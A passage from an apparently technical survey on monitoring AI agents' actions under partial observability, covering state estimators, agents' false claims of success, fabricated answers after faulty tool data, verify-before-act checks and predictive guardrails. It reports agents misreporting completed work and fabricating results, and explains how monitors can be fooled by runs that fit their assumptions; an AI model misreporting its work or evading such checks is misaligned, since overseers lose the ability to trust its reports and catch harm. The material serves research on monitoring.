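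The estimator now attaches a probability to each candidate. If p(i) is the current probability of state i, the new probability of state j after observation o is

p′(j) ∝ Pr(o | j) × Σᵢ p(i) Pr(j | i).

The sum predicts the next state, and the factor Pr(o | j) corrects the prediction with the observation. During a gap there is no observation, so the estimator only predicts.

Suppose colleagues have made the manual payment in 10% of past weeks, split evenly between Monday and Tuesday. On Tuesday evening the probabilities are 90% for no payment and 5% for each day. A balance of 95,000 on Wednesday rules out Monday, which raises "no payment" to 94.7% and Tuesday to 5.3%. If Wednesday's reading is missing, the probabilities do not change. A balance of 75,000 on Thursday then rules out "no payment" and leaves Monday and Tuesday equally likely. Both violate the invariant, so the missing reading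 leaves the order date unknown but does not change Thursday's verdict.

Bartocci and Grosu report that this calculation often added more than ten times the overhead of monitoring the events themselves, which defeats the purpose of switching the monitor off. They describe two versions with lower overhead. One computes the results in advance and stores them in a table, which needs more memory as the accuracy rises. The other, particle filtering, represents the probabilities with many simulated copies of the program. It moves each copy forward at random, weights it by how well it fits the next observation, and resamples the copies by weight. Reading part of the program's state at the end of a gap (a "peek event") adds little overhead and can also narrow down the candidates.

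*A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that is sent a message by ground control every 30 minutes. While the rover is driving itself, the message is a routine ping with probability 90%, an order to go at maximum speed with 5%, an order to stop with 3% and an order to slow down with 2%. The rover can reason about a missing message only because it knows when one was due. If a message goes missing, it should assign 90% to the state in which it still drives itself. The next message can show whether it is in that state, because ground control sends pings only to a self-driving rover and "keep" only to one under its command.

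### Monitoring under assumptions

All these methods rely on a model, which is a set of assumptions about what the process can do. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* expresses the assumptions as a timed automaton, which is a state machine with clocks. Its set-based estimator also accepts vague observations, such as "the event occurred between times 15 and 16". Besides the three usual verdicts, it can return "out-of-model" when no run allowed by the assumptions fits the observations.

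In one experiment, a simulated system produced ten events in a fixed order, each 50 to 100 time units after the previous one. The tenth had to come within 675 units of the first. A monitor with a model of the system can calculate the least and most time the remaining events can take. If the eighth event comes 400 units after the first, the last two take at most 200 more, so the system will meet the deadline. Over 1,000 random runs, the monitor with the model reached a definite verdict before the tenth event in 522 runs. Without the model, the monitor did so in 33 runs, all after the deadline had passed. It also left 510 runs undecided after the tenth event, because it could not rule out another first event that would start a new deadline.

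The second experiment involved a fault that the monitor could not observe directly. A healthy conveyor belt processes an item in 8 to 10 time units, and a faulty one in 7 to 9. The monitor received start, stop and move signals with a timing uncertainty of 2 units, so one item was often inconclusive, but several together could reveal the fault. In one example, the first item's timing fit both a healthy and a faulty belt, but the second item finished by time 18, and on a healthy belt it could not have finished before time 19. In 1,000 simulated faulty runs, the monitor detected the fault after two signals in 93 runs and after 77 signals in the slowest. It could never return "satisfied", because a fault could always occur later.

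Long stretches of hidden events added little computing time. After 5,000 in a row, the slowest response took 32 milliseconds. Larger models slowed the monitor more. In a scheduling example with two jobs, the model had 14 locations and the monitor responded within 0.1 milliseconds. With nine jobs, the model had 14,336 locations and the slowest response took 1.3 seconds. A model of a firm in which dozens of people and agents act at once would probably be too large for this method unless the designer simplified it heavily.

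The runs in the first two experiments came from the assumed model, and the run in the third was chosen to fit it. The experiments measure how much a true assumption helps, but don't test what happens when an assumption is false.

### Assumptions about agents and other people

Assumptions are most reliable when neither the agent nor its colleagues can change the facts behind them, as with the interest rate on the savings account. The assumption of a two-day posting time is less reliable, because the agent or a colleague may be able to choose an express payment that posts the same day. A model that omits express payments would then be wrong.

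Frequencies learned from past behaviour can become outdated. If an agent starts emailing colleagues to ask them to pay urgent invoices by hand, manual payments may occur in more than the expected 10% of weeks. Updating the agent's underlying model can also make probabilities learned from earlier runs inaccurate. By contrast, the set-based estimator depends only on which events are possible, so it remains correct if a rare payment becomes common. Events missed during gaps in monitoring may differ from the recorded ones, for example if engineers save computing time by switching monitoring off when the agent is busiest.

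A machine with a worn bearing produces a healthy-looking run only by chance, but an adaptive agent trained or instructed to avoid alarms may produce such runs regularly. Security researchers study the same situation with the aim of keeping events hidden. They call a system opaque if an observer can never be certain that a secret event has occurred, and Bollig treats opacity as the dual of diagnosability.

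In the two-account example, a transfer and a small purchase are enough to make the monitor's estimate wrong. Suppose an agent moves 10,000 from the current account into savings just after a reading, so that interest for the period rises from 400 to 500. If the agent also spends 100 from the current account, the total still grows by exactly 400, and the monitor still estimates savings of 40,000. The current account now holds 69,900, well short of payroll. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since the 100 could be an ordinary purchase. The monitor would not return "out-of-model", because the readings fit its model perfectly.

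A designer can guard against this by assuming less, but the monitor then returns fewer definite verdicts. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* proves that narrower assumptions never make a verdict less specific. If the firm no longer assumes that colleagues order manual payments only on Monday or Tuesday, a balance of 95,000 on Thursday does not rule out a payment ordered on Wednesday or Thursday, so the monitor cannot return "satisfied" before payday. The firm could get the verdict back by having the bank refuse manual payments after Tuesday, so that the assumption no longer depends on what its staff or its agent do.

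## Agent reports, tool responses and independent checks as evidence of state

Even a good model of a process gives wrong verdicts if its inputs are wrong. Evidence about what an agent has done comes from three sources: the agent's own report, the response from the tool it called (such as "payment accepted" or an error), and an independent check of the process state that does not rely on the agent's account, such as asking the bank for its list of payments.

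| Source | In the payroll example | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | "I have paid the supplier" | The agent never sent the payment or misread the response |
| Tool response | A timeout error | The bank made the payment, but its reply never arrived |
| Independent read | The bank's list of payments | The list is out of date, or the check covers too little |

### Claims of success that the database contradicts

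Customer-service agents sometimes tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) calls this false success, where the agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the environment contradicts the claim.

Advani studied recorded runs from two benchmarks, including τ²-bench, in which agents handle simulated customer requests and a program compares the final database with the one the task requires. Of 9,876 runs by eight families of models, 1,730 failed. Advani used text patterns to sort the closing messages of the failed runs into 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. A human reader agreed with the patterns on 91.5% of a sample of 200. False successes made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated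 customer can also check the state. The customer's ability to check may explain the low telecom figure, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis, and the evidence comes from one domain with 15 false successes.

The other benchmark, AppWorld, gives coding agents tasks in personal apps such as email and payments, and unit tests check whether the apps' data changed as required. An agent ends a run by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Advani started with 8,190 runs by four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, under four agent designs. Agents with two of the designs wrote "success" every time they finished, so Advani excluded those designs, along with all runs that ended without a status. That left 1,879 failed runs. The agent had written "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8%).

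The three-in-four figure is a share of failures, not of all tasks. A monitor that relies on the agent's status needs the share of success claims that are false. In Advani's counts, the two remaining designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and about 71% of those claims were false. The rate for a current agent is probably lower, because the models tested are old and often failed the tasks.

The agent writes the status to the database, so a monitor that reads this field is reading the agent's report rather than a separate record of the outcome.

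Developers often have a second language model read the transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on τ²-bench with five kinds of prompt and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the agent's closing message. Giving it the full task specification did not help. The judges seem to have treated confident language as evidence of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs that ended in a confident claim 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than runs that ended in an admission of failure.

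On AppWorld, the judges saw the list of calls and, in two of three conditions, the task instruction. The best score was 0.54, from GPT-4o when the prompt also pointed out that read-only calls cannot complete a task that requires a change. Advani concludes that the judges took long sequences of calls as a sign of success. The score is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems, because all 200 runs had failed, half with a false claim of success and half with an admission of failure. A judge that correctly rejected every run with equal confidence would have scored 0.5.

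A simple classifier that Advani trained on word patterns did better on τ²-bench, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If people review the 10% of runs it ranks as most suspicious, they catch 72% of false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge, but half of the runs they review are false alarms. The classifier relies on phrases such as "has been" and "successfully" and uses no information from the database. Its AUROC fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse.

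The arguments of a tool call are better evidence of what an agent tried to do than its closing message. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test in which the Singapore and Korea AI safety institutes ran three agents on 12 routine tasks. Reviewers found that what the agents claimed did not always match what they did, so to decide whether an agent had put a credential in an email, the judges examined the call that sent the email instead of the agent's final answer. But the call shows only what the agent requested, and the tool may have done something else.

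### When the tool's response does not match its effect

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, distinguish the response channel, through which an agent learns about a call, from the effect channel, through which the call changes the world. A call is atomic if the response always matches the effect. They describe four kinds of non-atomic failure:

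- Timeout after dispatch: the server carries out the request, but the agent stops waiting before the reply arrives.
- Delayed visibility: the change has happened, but a read directly afterwards still returns the old state.
- Partial success: the server makes only some of the changes, and may still return a success code.
- Stale conflict: another program has changed the data since the agent last read it, so the request fails.

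Suppose the firm holds 95,000, payroll is 80,000, and the agent pays an invoice of 9,000. The bank makes the payment, which leaves 86,000, but the reply times out. If the agent assumes that nothing happened, it pays again and leaves 77,000, which is 3,000 too little for payroll. Verify-before-retry is a procedure for avoiding this:

1. The software gives the payment an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the bank recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.
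2. It sends the payment. A clear success or a clear refusal ends the procedure, but a timeout is ambiguous.
3. After a timeout, the software waits briefly and reads the bank's list of payments. It looks for the right invoice number, payee and amount, because an incomplete or unrelated payment would not settle the invoice.
4. If the payment is there, the software reports success and does not pay again. If the list is inconclusive, it waits and reads again. If the payment is absent, it sends the request again with the same key.
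5. After a fixed number of rounds, it stops and reports failure, although "undecided" would be more accurate if every read was inconclusive.

In the example, the read finds the payment of 9,000, and the balance stays at 86,000. The key protects the firm against paying twice when a read misses the payment. If the bank's list does not show the payment yet, the software sends the request again, but a bank that honours the key ignores the repeat request.

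The procedure also accepts a success response without checking it, even though a partial success can produce one. A designer could fix this by reading the state after every payment, but a listed payment may still not have settled.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested the method in a simulator, on two tasks that did not involve payments. In one, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. They ran each combination of task, fault level and method 25 times with the same small model, and counted the runs in which the agent repeated a side effect:

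| Fault level | Customer task: plain retry | Customer task: verify first | Invoice task: plain retry | Invoice task: verify first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

At the high fault level, where 35% of calls timed out after dispatch, the completion rate rose from 64% to 100% for customer tasks and from 96% to 100% for invoice tasks. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the agent in the plain version was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out the keys.

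A separate run of the customer task suggests that checking affects the duplicate rate more than retrying does. Duplicates occurred in about 42% of runs with plain retries, 20% when the agent checked but never retried, and 28% when it checked and then retried if necessary. The difference between the last two figures may be due to chance, but every retry creates another opportunity for a duplicate.

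### Wrong data without an error

A timeout alerts the agent to a problem, but some faults produce no error. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) compared the two kinds of fault in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They gave four agents 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and made a particular tool call fail. The nine kinds of fault included denied permissions and queries that returned only some of their rows.

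Across 2,100 faulted runs, the agents answered correctly in 19–68% of runs, depending on the model. In 6–26% they fabricated an answer, which Kaynar and colleagues define as asserting wrong or unsupported values. In the remaining runs they reported the failure or gave no result.

Agents fabricated most often after receiving partial data, in 38.3% of those runs. When they were denied permission, they fabricated in 15.3% of runs and honestly reported failure in 78.1%. In one example, an agent had to add up a company's revenue, but the tool returned only half the rows. The agent reported 32,000 instead of the correct total, 48,750. "Fabricated" is a harsh word for this, since the agent correctly added the numbers it received.

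Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it and bases an answer on it. The agent received partial or malformed data in 609 runs. In 554 of these, it repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in a fabricated answer.

They then added a monitor that checks final answers mostly in code. It rejects an answer if none of its main values appears in any tool output, and it recomputes sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent retrieved. A stronger language model also checked for problems during the run. Together these measures reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. An earlier version asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, and its vetoes were little better than chance. Of 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39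 rejected correct ones.

The code compares the answer with the tool's output, so it would accept the total of 32,000, which is the sum of the rows the query returned. To catch this error, a monitor needs a read that bypasses the faulty query, such as a separate count of the rows in the table.

### Measuring the result before claiming it

In computer-aided design, software can measure the finished part directly. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, had four models write code for 13 mechanical parts, such as a flange with a ring of bolt holes. They count an attempt as a silent failure if the code produces a valid solid, the agent reports that it is done, and the part fails at least one requirement.

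When the models wrote the code in one go, 22 of 156 attempts were silent failures. In another 156 attempts, software ran the code and returned the part's measurements, but not the target values. The software accepted "done" only after the agent had received measurements of its final version. Silent failures fell to 5, and the share of completion claims that were correct rose from 64% to 96%.

When agents received the same measurements but could claim completion under the earlier, looser rule, 14 of 156 attempts were silent failures, so feedback alone does not explain the improvement. The looser rule let an agent submit new code and declare it finished before anyone had measured the result, and a measurement of an earlier version does not show whether the final version is correct.

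The measuring program also made errors. When Rodrigues and colleagues tightened its checks and regraded 519 attempts, 18 verdicts changed from pass to fail and none changed the other way. The original checks had missed 17 of the 48 silent failures in that set, or about a third.

In one task, the specification of an L-shaped bracket could be read as giving the base a depth of either 40 mm or 48 mm. The program used one reading and a human engineer used the other. Measurement could not show which was right, because the difference was in how the specification was interpreted.

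### Facts that have not yet appeared

These measurements come after the agent has made something. To prevent a harmful action, a monitor must decide beforehand, and the deciding fact may be missing from everything it can read. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) proves a limit for this case. It considers two worlds that differ in a single fact, such as whether the owner of a resource has approved an action, so that the action is authorised in one world and unauthorised in the other. The reveal is the first step at which the agent receives an observation that differs between the worlds.

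Let Cₜ be the agent's context at step t, meaning everything it has read and written so far. If t comes before the reveal, Cₜ has the same distribution in both worlds. A monitor M that reads only Cₜ therefore raises an alarm equally often in each:

Pr[M(Cₜ) = alarm | authorised] = Pr[M(Cₜ) = alarm | unauthorised].

The proof is by induction on the agent's steps. Both worlds start with the same task and tools, so the agent starts with the same context. Given the same context, the model chooses its next action with the same probabilities. Before the reveal, the same action leads to the same observation in both worlds, so the next context also has the same distribution.

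Reading the model's internal activations does not help, because the model computes them from the context and its fixed weights. In the experiments, monitors scored an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.51 on violations that came before the reveal, which is no better than guessing.

Outside a matched test, the two worlds may differ in other ways, and a monitor may use those differences to do better than chance. For example, unapproved payment requests might arrive late at night more often than approved ones. But some approved requests also arrive at night, so a monitor that must decide each case correctly has to fetch the approval record. Fayyazi and colleagues call this verify-before-act.

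*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) uses paired worlds to show how the same action can be safe in one state and a violation in another. Each pair has a benign world and a risky world, with the same request, available actions and rules for how actions take effect, but the two differ in one authoritative fact. The agent chooses one of three scripts, and software replays that script in both worlds. Suppose a policy requires someone to verify a supplier's bank details before the firm pays. Paying complies with the policy in the benign world, where a colleague has already verified them, but violates it in the risky world, where nobody has.

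| Script | Benign world | Risky world |
|---|---|---|
| Pay directly | Paid, no violation | Paid, policy violated |
| Verify the details, then pay | Paid, no violation | Paid, no violation |
| Do nothing | Not paid, no violation | Not paid, no violation |

The direct payment produces the same request in both worlds, so a monitor that reads only the request cannot distinguish the safe payment from the violation. Zhu's software bases its decisions on the recorded events and the resulting state, without using a language-model judge.

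Zhu used the design to measure how a message from another agent affects the choice of script. In teams of four, agents violated the policy in 21.4% of risky worlds when they received the real message, 5.0% when they received a neutral placebo, and 1.0% when they received no message. In other tasks, the agent could learn how to complete the required check only from the message. Delivering it raised safe completions by 74.2 percentage points, so withholding messages is not a safe default. The tasks were synthetic and involved a single choice, no human validated the policies, and the rates do not estimate how often deployed agents break rules.

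### Choosing which fact to fetch

A check before an action helps only if it can tell apart the possible states that matter. *SafeCommit* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must delete temporary files and email a completion note. The agent's memory lists a folder as disposable and an address as approved, but either entry may be out of date. The folder's path may now be a link to other files, or the recipient may no longer be valid. Checking the link and its owner resolves the first doubt, and looking up the recipient in a directory resolves the second, but asking "are you sure?" may not resolve either.

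Some checks run before the action without fetching any such fact. The verifiers in *Look Before You Leap* (2026) determine whether a command, as written, can take effect validly and unambiguously, but not whether the intended change is correct, so a well-formed command to delete the wrong folder could pass. The paper assumes that the agent makes honest mistakes and does not try to game the check.

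*From Evidence to Action* (2026) requires an agent to investigate whether a necessary condition holds, and to stop without acting if the condition is violated or the agent cannot determine whether it holds. An agent that refuses immediately does not meet this standard, because it has not checked whether there was a reason to refuse.

Checks also take time and can be wrong. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) works out when a check cannot change the decision. Suppose the agent's premise has a 10% chance of being false, a check is right 90% of the time, and not acting carries a loss of 100. A confirmation lowers the probability that the premise is false to 1.2%, while a contradiction raises it to 50%.

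If acting on a false premise costs less than 200, the agent should act whatever the check returns, so the check is useless. If it costs more than 8,200, the expected loss is above 100 even when the check confirms the premise, so the agent should not act based on this check. Between those amounts, the result can change the decision, and the check is worthwhile if it is cheap enough. A check that is right 99% of the time raises the upper limit to 89,200, so an accurate read of the bank's records can justify large payments that a less reliable check could not.

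## Predicting the state an action will produce

An invariant over the process state can hold until an agent's action breaks it. If the firm has 95,000 and owes 80,000 in wages, the payroll invariant holds while the agent's request to pay a 20,000 invoice waits for approval, and fails once the bank makes the payment. Even a monitor that observes the account perfectly can detect this violation only after the payment. To prevent it, the monitor has to evaluate the invariant in the state the payment would produce, which nobody can observe yet.

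### The check before each call

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, describe the usual procedure. Let s be the monitor's record of the current state and t the tool call the agent proposes. A transition function Δ gives the next state for every state and call:

s′ = Δ(s, t).

For each call, the monitor goes through this cycle:

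1. Intercept the call before it takes effect.
2. Compute the predicted state s′.
3. Evaluate the invariant in s′.
4. If the invariant holds, release the call and store s′ as the new current state. If it fails, block the call, keep s, and tell the agent why, so that it can try something else.

For the invoice of 20,000, Δ subtracts the payment from the balance and predicts a new balance of 75,000. The invariant fails at that balance, so the monitor blocks the call.

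The verdict applies to s′, which may differ from the state the call would produce. The monitor may have inferred the current state wrongly, or Δ may omit an effect. Suppose the bank charges 25 for each payment and Δ omits this fee. For an invoice of 14,980, the monitor predicts 80,020 and releases the payment, but the firm ends up with 79,995. The error of 25 changes the verdict because the predicted margin was 20. A designer who knows how large the error can be can set the monitor to require a margin at least that large.

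Errors can also build up, because the monitor stores its own prediction in step 4 instead of a new reading. After ten payments, the stored balance would be 250 too high. Reading the account between payments would correct this.

### Transition rules written by hand

An engineer can write Δ for payments as a subtraction. Solko-Breslin and colleagues write similar rules for file commands, to track which files contain sensitive data. Under these rules, a copy is sensitive if the original is, a merged file is sensitive if either source is, and a redacted file is sensitive if the source was sensitive and the redaction failed.

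Often the monitor has only probabilities for the facts these rules use. Suppose an agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B and wants to send the merged file to an outside vendor. A classifier puts the probability that A is sensitive at 90% and that B is sensitive at 20%. The redaction tool fails 10% of the time. If these events are independent, the probability of a leak is

0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and then 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

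But the events may be correlated. The tool might fail on exactly the kind of data that A contains, in which case the redacted file is sensitive with probability 10%, not 9%. If B is also sensitive only when the redacted file is not, the two risks add up to 30%. A monitor that blocks at 30% would stop the email under this worst case but release it under the assumption of independence. The gap can be much larger when the same redaction tool runs twice. If it misses the same item both times, the failure rate stays at 10%, whereas assuming independence would put it at 1%.

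Calculating the exact worst case means considering every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore solve a smaller optimisation problem whose answer is provably never below the exact worst case but may be above it, so the monitor may block some safe calls. On benchmarks of command-line agents, they report a better trade-off between security and usefulness than earlier methods.

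The guarantee holds only if attackers cannot make the tools fail more often, which is a strong assumption if an attacker can write the text that the classifier reads. The guarantee also depends on the rules. If an engineer labels a command that copies data as one that creates a clean file, the monitor will calculate a low risk for a file full of secrets.

### Three learned predictors

Nobody can write a rule for every button on every website, so some researchers learn a predictor from data or use a language model that already has relevant knowledge. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a probabilistic model from records of earlier runs. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to describe what an action will lead to. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to predict the next state as a list of numbers.

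| System | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| ProbGuard | The current state, reduced to a few true-or-false facts | The probability that the run stays safe from now on |
| SafePred | The screen contents, proposed action, task, plan, safety policies and recent steps | A text forecast of near and later effects, the policies they would violate, and a risk score |
| DreamGuard | The task, the run so far and the proposed action | Scores for immediate and accumulating risk, and a decision to pass, hold or block |

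ProbGuard's model is a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Wang and colleagues estimate the probability of moving from state i to state j as

(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ).

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from i to j, nᵢ is the number of all recorded moves from i, and kᵢ is the number of states that can follow i. Adding 1 keeps a possible move from getting a probability of zero just because it was never recorded. The monitor then calculates the probability of never reaching an unsafe state and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold. Since the calculation starts from the current state, not the proposed action, it forecasts how runs usually continue from that state. It would not distinguish a harmless payment from a ruinous one if both were proposed in the same state.

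Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on seven simulated driving scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, and it gave a warning before every one. At a threshold that caused no false alarms, the average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across scenarios. A hundredth of a second is too short to brake, but a much stricter threshold gave 15 seconds in that scenario. They learned each model from only 30 runs, which they acknowledge is far too few for the statistical guarantee their method can offer. Even with enough runs, the guarantee would apply to the simplified states rather than to actual road conditions. In simulated household tasks, adding warnings to the agent's prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept task completion at 80% of its original level. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but fewer tasks were completed.

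Chen and colleagues designed SafePred for harm that appears later. In their example, an agent upgrades a computer's main Python installation to make one project run and breaks other software that depends on the old version. If SafePred's risk score exceeds a threshold, the agent receives the forecast, revises its plan and proposes another action.

The paper tests the method with an agent based on GPT-4o. On WASP, a set of web tasks with planted malicious instructions, the share of tasks in which the agent complied with the safety policies rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. On OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, it rose from 87% to 99%. The agent also completed more tasks in both sets. A language model judged compliance, so the compliance figures include any mistakes it made.

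The results are weaker evidence about delayed harm. Chen and colleagues class all the WASP attacks as short-term risks. On the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, the agent already complied 93.2% of the time without any guardrail. When guardrails labeled single steps of recorded runs as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the best guardrail that did not predict consequences.

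DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per call, while SafePred took more than seven seconds in the tests by Lin and colleagues. But a person cannot read DreamGuard's predicted state, so an operator cannot compare it with what happened or work out which invariant was at risk.

To set a threshold, Lin and colleagues record the highest risk score in each of a set of safe runs and choose a value that only a small share of those runs exceed. This controls false alarms as long as new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. On unseen runs from SafetyDrift, the benchmark used for training, DreamGuard flagged 96.3% of unsafe runs and 3.7% of safe ones. With the same thresholds on three other benchmarks, it flagged 74–77% of unsafe runs and 10–29% of safe ones. It intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3% of unsafe SafetyDrift runs, but in only 34.8% of unsafe runs on a benchmark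 of data leaks and unauthorised access.

### Defining failure by outcomes

A monitor that predicts only one step ahead may detect a failure too late to prevent it. A car may be clear of an obstacle now and a moment from now, yet be moving too fast to stop before hitting it. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) address this with a method from control theory. They define failure as a set of world states, such as a collision or a bank balance below the user's living costs, rather than as a kind of text the agent might produce.

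A margin function ℓ(s) measures how far a state s is from failure and is negative once failure has occurred. For payroll, it would be cash minus wages due. Let z be the agent's internal picture of the situation, based on what it has observed and done. The safety value of z is

V(z) = max over policies of [ min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ) ].

Each policy, or way of acting, leads to some smallest margin over time. V(z) is the largest value that this minimum takes under any policy. If V(z) is negative, no policy can avoid failure, even if the invariant holds now.

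Suppose it is Wednesday, the firm has 95,000, wages of 80,000 are due on Friday, and the bank will collect a loan instalment of 20,000 on Thursday. The agent can claim a prepayment of 10,000 from a customer, but only today. If it does, the firm has 85,000 after the instalment, so the smallest margin and V are both 5,000. If it doesn't, V falls to −5,000, although the account still holds 95,000 that evening. A monitor that checks the state right after each action would find nothing wrong on Wednesday, when the firm could still have prevented the shortfall.

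For a proposed action a, the guardrail estimates Q(z, a), the smallest margin that will occur if the agent takes a and then acts as safely as possible. If Q is positive, the guardrail allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes the action with the highest Q. Blocking alone would not help in the example, because the firm misses payroll if the agent does nothing.

Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, ReGuard, to estimate Q by trial and error in simulators. In a driving task described in text, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 85.2% for a controller with access to the simulator's true state. ReGuard tended to overestimate its ability to recover. It had classified as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which it failed to recover.

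They also tested a guardrail that predicts only whether the next action will cause a failure, and stops if so. It had the fewest crashes because stopping ended the simulation, but it didn't increase the number of runs that reached the goal. Adding a strong recovery policy barely helped, since the guardrail usually detected the danger too late to recover. This supports predicting more than one step ahead.

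The other experiments provide weaker evidence. In a shopping task, ReGuard had to bring a cart under $50 before checkout by removing at most five items. It succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, the same number as GPT-4o without special training. In another task, ReGuard advised a simulated human driver and raised the share of safe arrivals from 44.9% to 64.2%, but it was given the correct manoeuvre, so the task mainly tested whether it could word the advice persuasively.

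The method needs a simulator that reliably signals failure. Such simulators exist for simple driving tasks, but a firm would have to build one for its own finances, with simulated customers and banks that behave like the real ones.

### Whether predictions make agents safer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested prediction by a language model with newer agents. They compared agents without a predictor, agents that could consult one, and agents whose actions had to pass a check based on the prediction. In digital workflows such as filing reports, they scored safety and task completion from 0 to 100:

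| Agent | Safety: no predictor | Safety: optional | Safety: enforced | Completion: no predictor | Completion: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The enforced check raised the safety score of all four agents but used about six times as many tokens. In simulated household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but fell for the other three agents.

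Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictors on recorded runs. Many had high accuracy but missed a large share of the risky actions. This can happen when risky actions are rare. If 5 of 100 actions are risky, a predictor that never raises an alarm is 95% accurate. A predictor that flags one of the five, with no false alarms, is 96% accurate but has a recall (the share of risky actions it catches) of only 20%.

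Recall often fell when the predictor had to judge a later action instead of the one just proposed, although it did not fall steadily and it fell less for some models than for others. The scoring requires the predictor to identify the exact step. If an agent publishes private data at the third step and the predictor forecasts this for the fourth, the scoring counts a miss at the third step and a false alarm at the fourth, even though an operator might find that warning useful.

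Even a correct prediction helps only if it changes what the agent does. When consultation was optional, agents used the predictor in 25–47% of the digital workflows and at most 16% of the household tasks. In the workflows, they changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations, but they corrected at most 20% of unsafe actions. In one run, the predictor found no risk in a compliance report and the agent cited that finding when it filed the report, but the evaluator recorded an access-rule violation.

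Zhao and colleagues tested whether the content of predictions matters by replacing the explanations with irrelevant text. Qwen's safety score rose by a further 3.5 points and its completion score fell by 10.5. They take this as evidence that agents don't use the content faithfully. However, the check still used the original risk judgement to decide which actions to block, so the result shows mainly that blocking can improve safety without a useful explanation. When they also reversed the judgement, Qwen's safety score reached 90.1, but its completion score dropped to 13.7, and an agent that gets so little done has few chances to break a rule.

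They also replaced the prediction with a trial of the action in a copy of the environment, which comes close to using the true Δ. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, which suggests that prediction errors had been lowering it. The scores for Qwen and GLM hardly changed. A trial covers only one action and the safety rules that the software can check, so violations can still occur later in the run.

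### Conflicting results and different measures

Chen and colleagues found that agents completed more tasks with the SafePred guardrail, while Zhao and colleagues, whose enforced check follows SafePred's design, mostly found that agents completed fewer. The two studies used different agents and tasks, and Chen and colleagues also had the agent revise its whole plan after a warning. This revision may explain part of the difference, since removing it lowered task success in their tests on long-term risks.

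Lin and colleagues ran SafePred themselves and found that it flagged only 37.0% of unsafe SafetyDrift runs, and 44.4% of safe ones. These figures measure something different from the compliance rates of 97.6% and 99%, which count every task in which the agent followed the rules, even if it would have done so without SafePred. Lin and colleagues measured how often SafePred raised an alarm during recorded runs known to be unsafe, where it could not steer the agent towards a safer action. Their measure is more relevant to an operator who needs the monitor to stop a bad payment, and SafePred scored poorly on it in all four benchmarks.

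The long warning times of ProbGuard and DreamGuard are compatible with the falling recall that Zhao and colleagues measured, because neither system has to predict the step at which a violation will happen. ProbGuard forecasts whether a violation will happen at any point in the future, and Lin and colleagues count any intervention before the first hazardous step as early. A monitor can therefore be useful for calling in a person hours before payday even if it can't identify which of the next six payments to block.

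## What a monitor can observe of financial state

A firm can pay its wages on Friday only if it has enough money left after its pending payments. Banks, shops and payment networks each record some of these payments, at different times, and some obligations appear in none of their records.

### The life of a card payment

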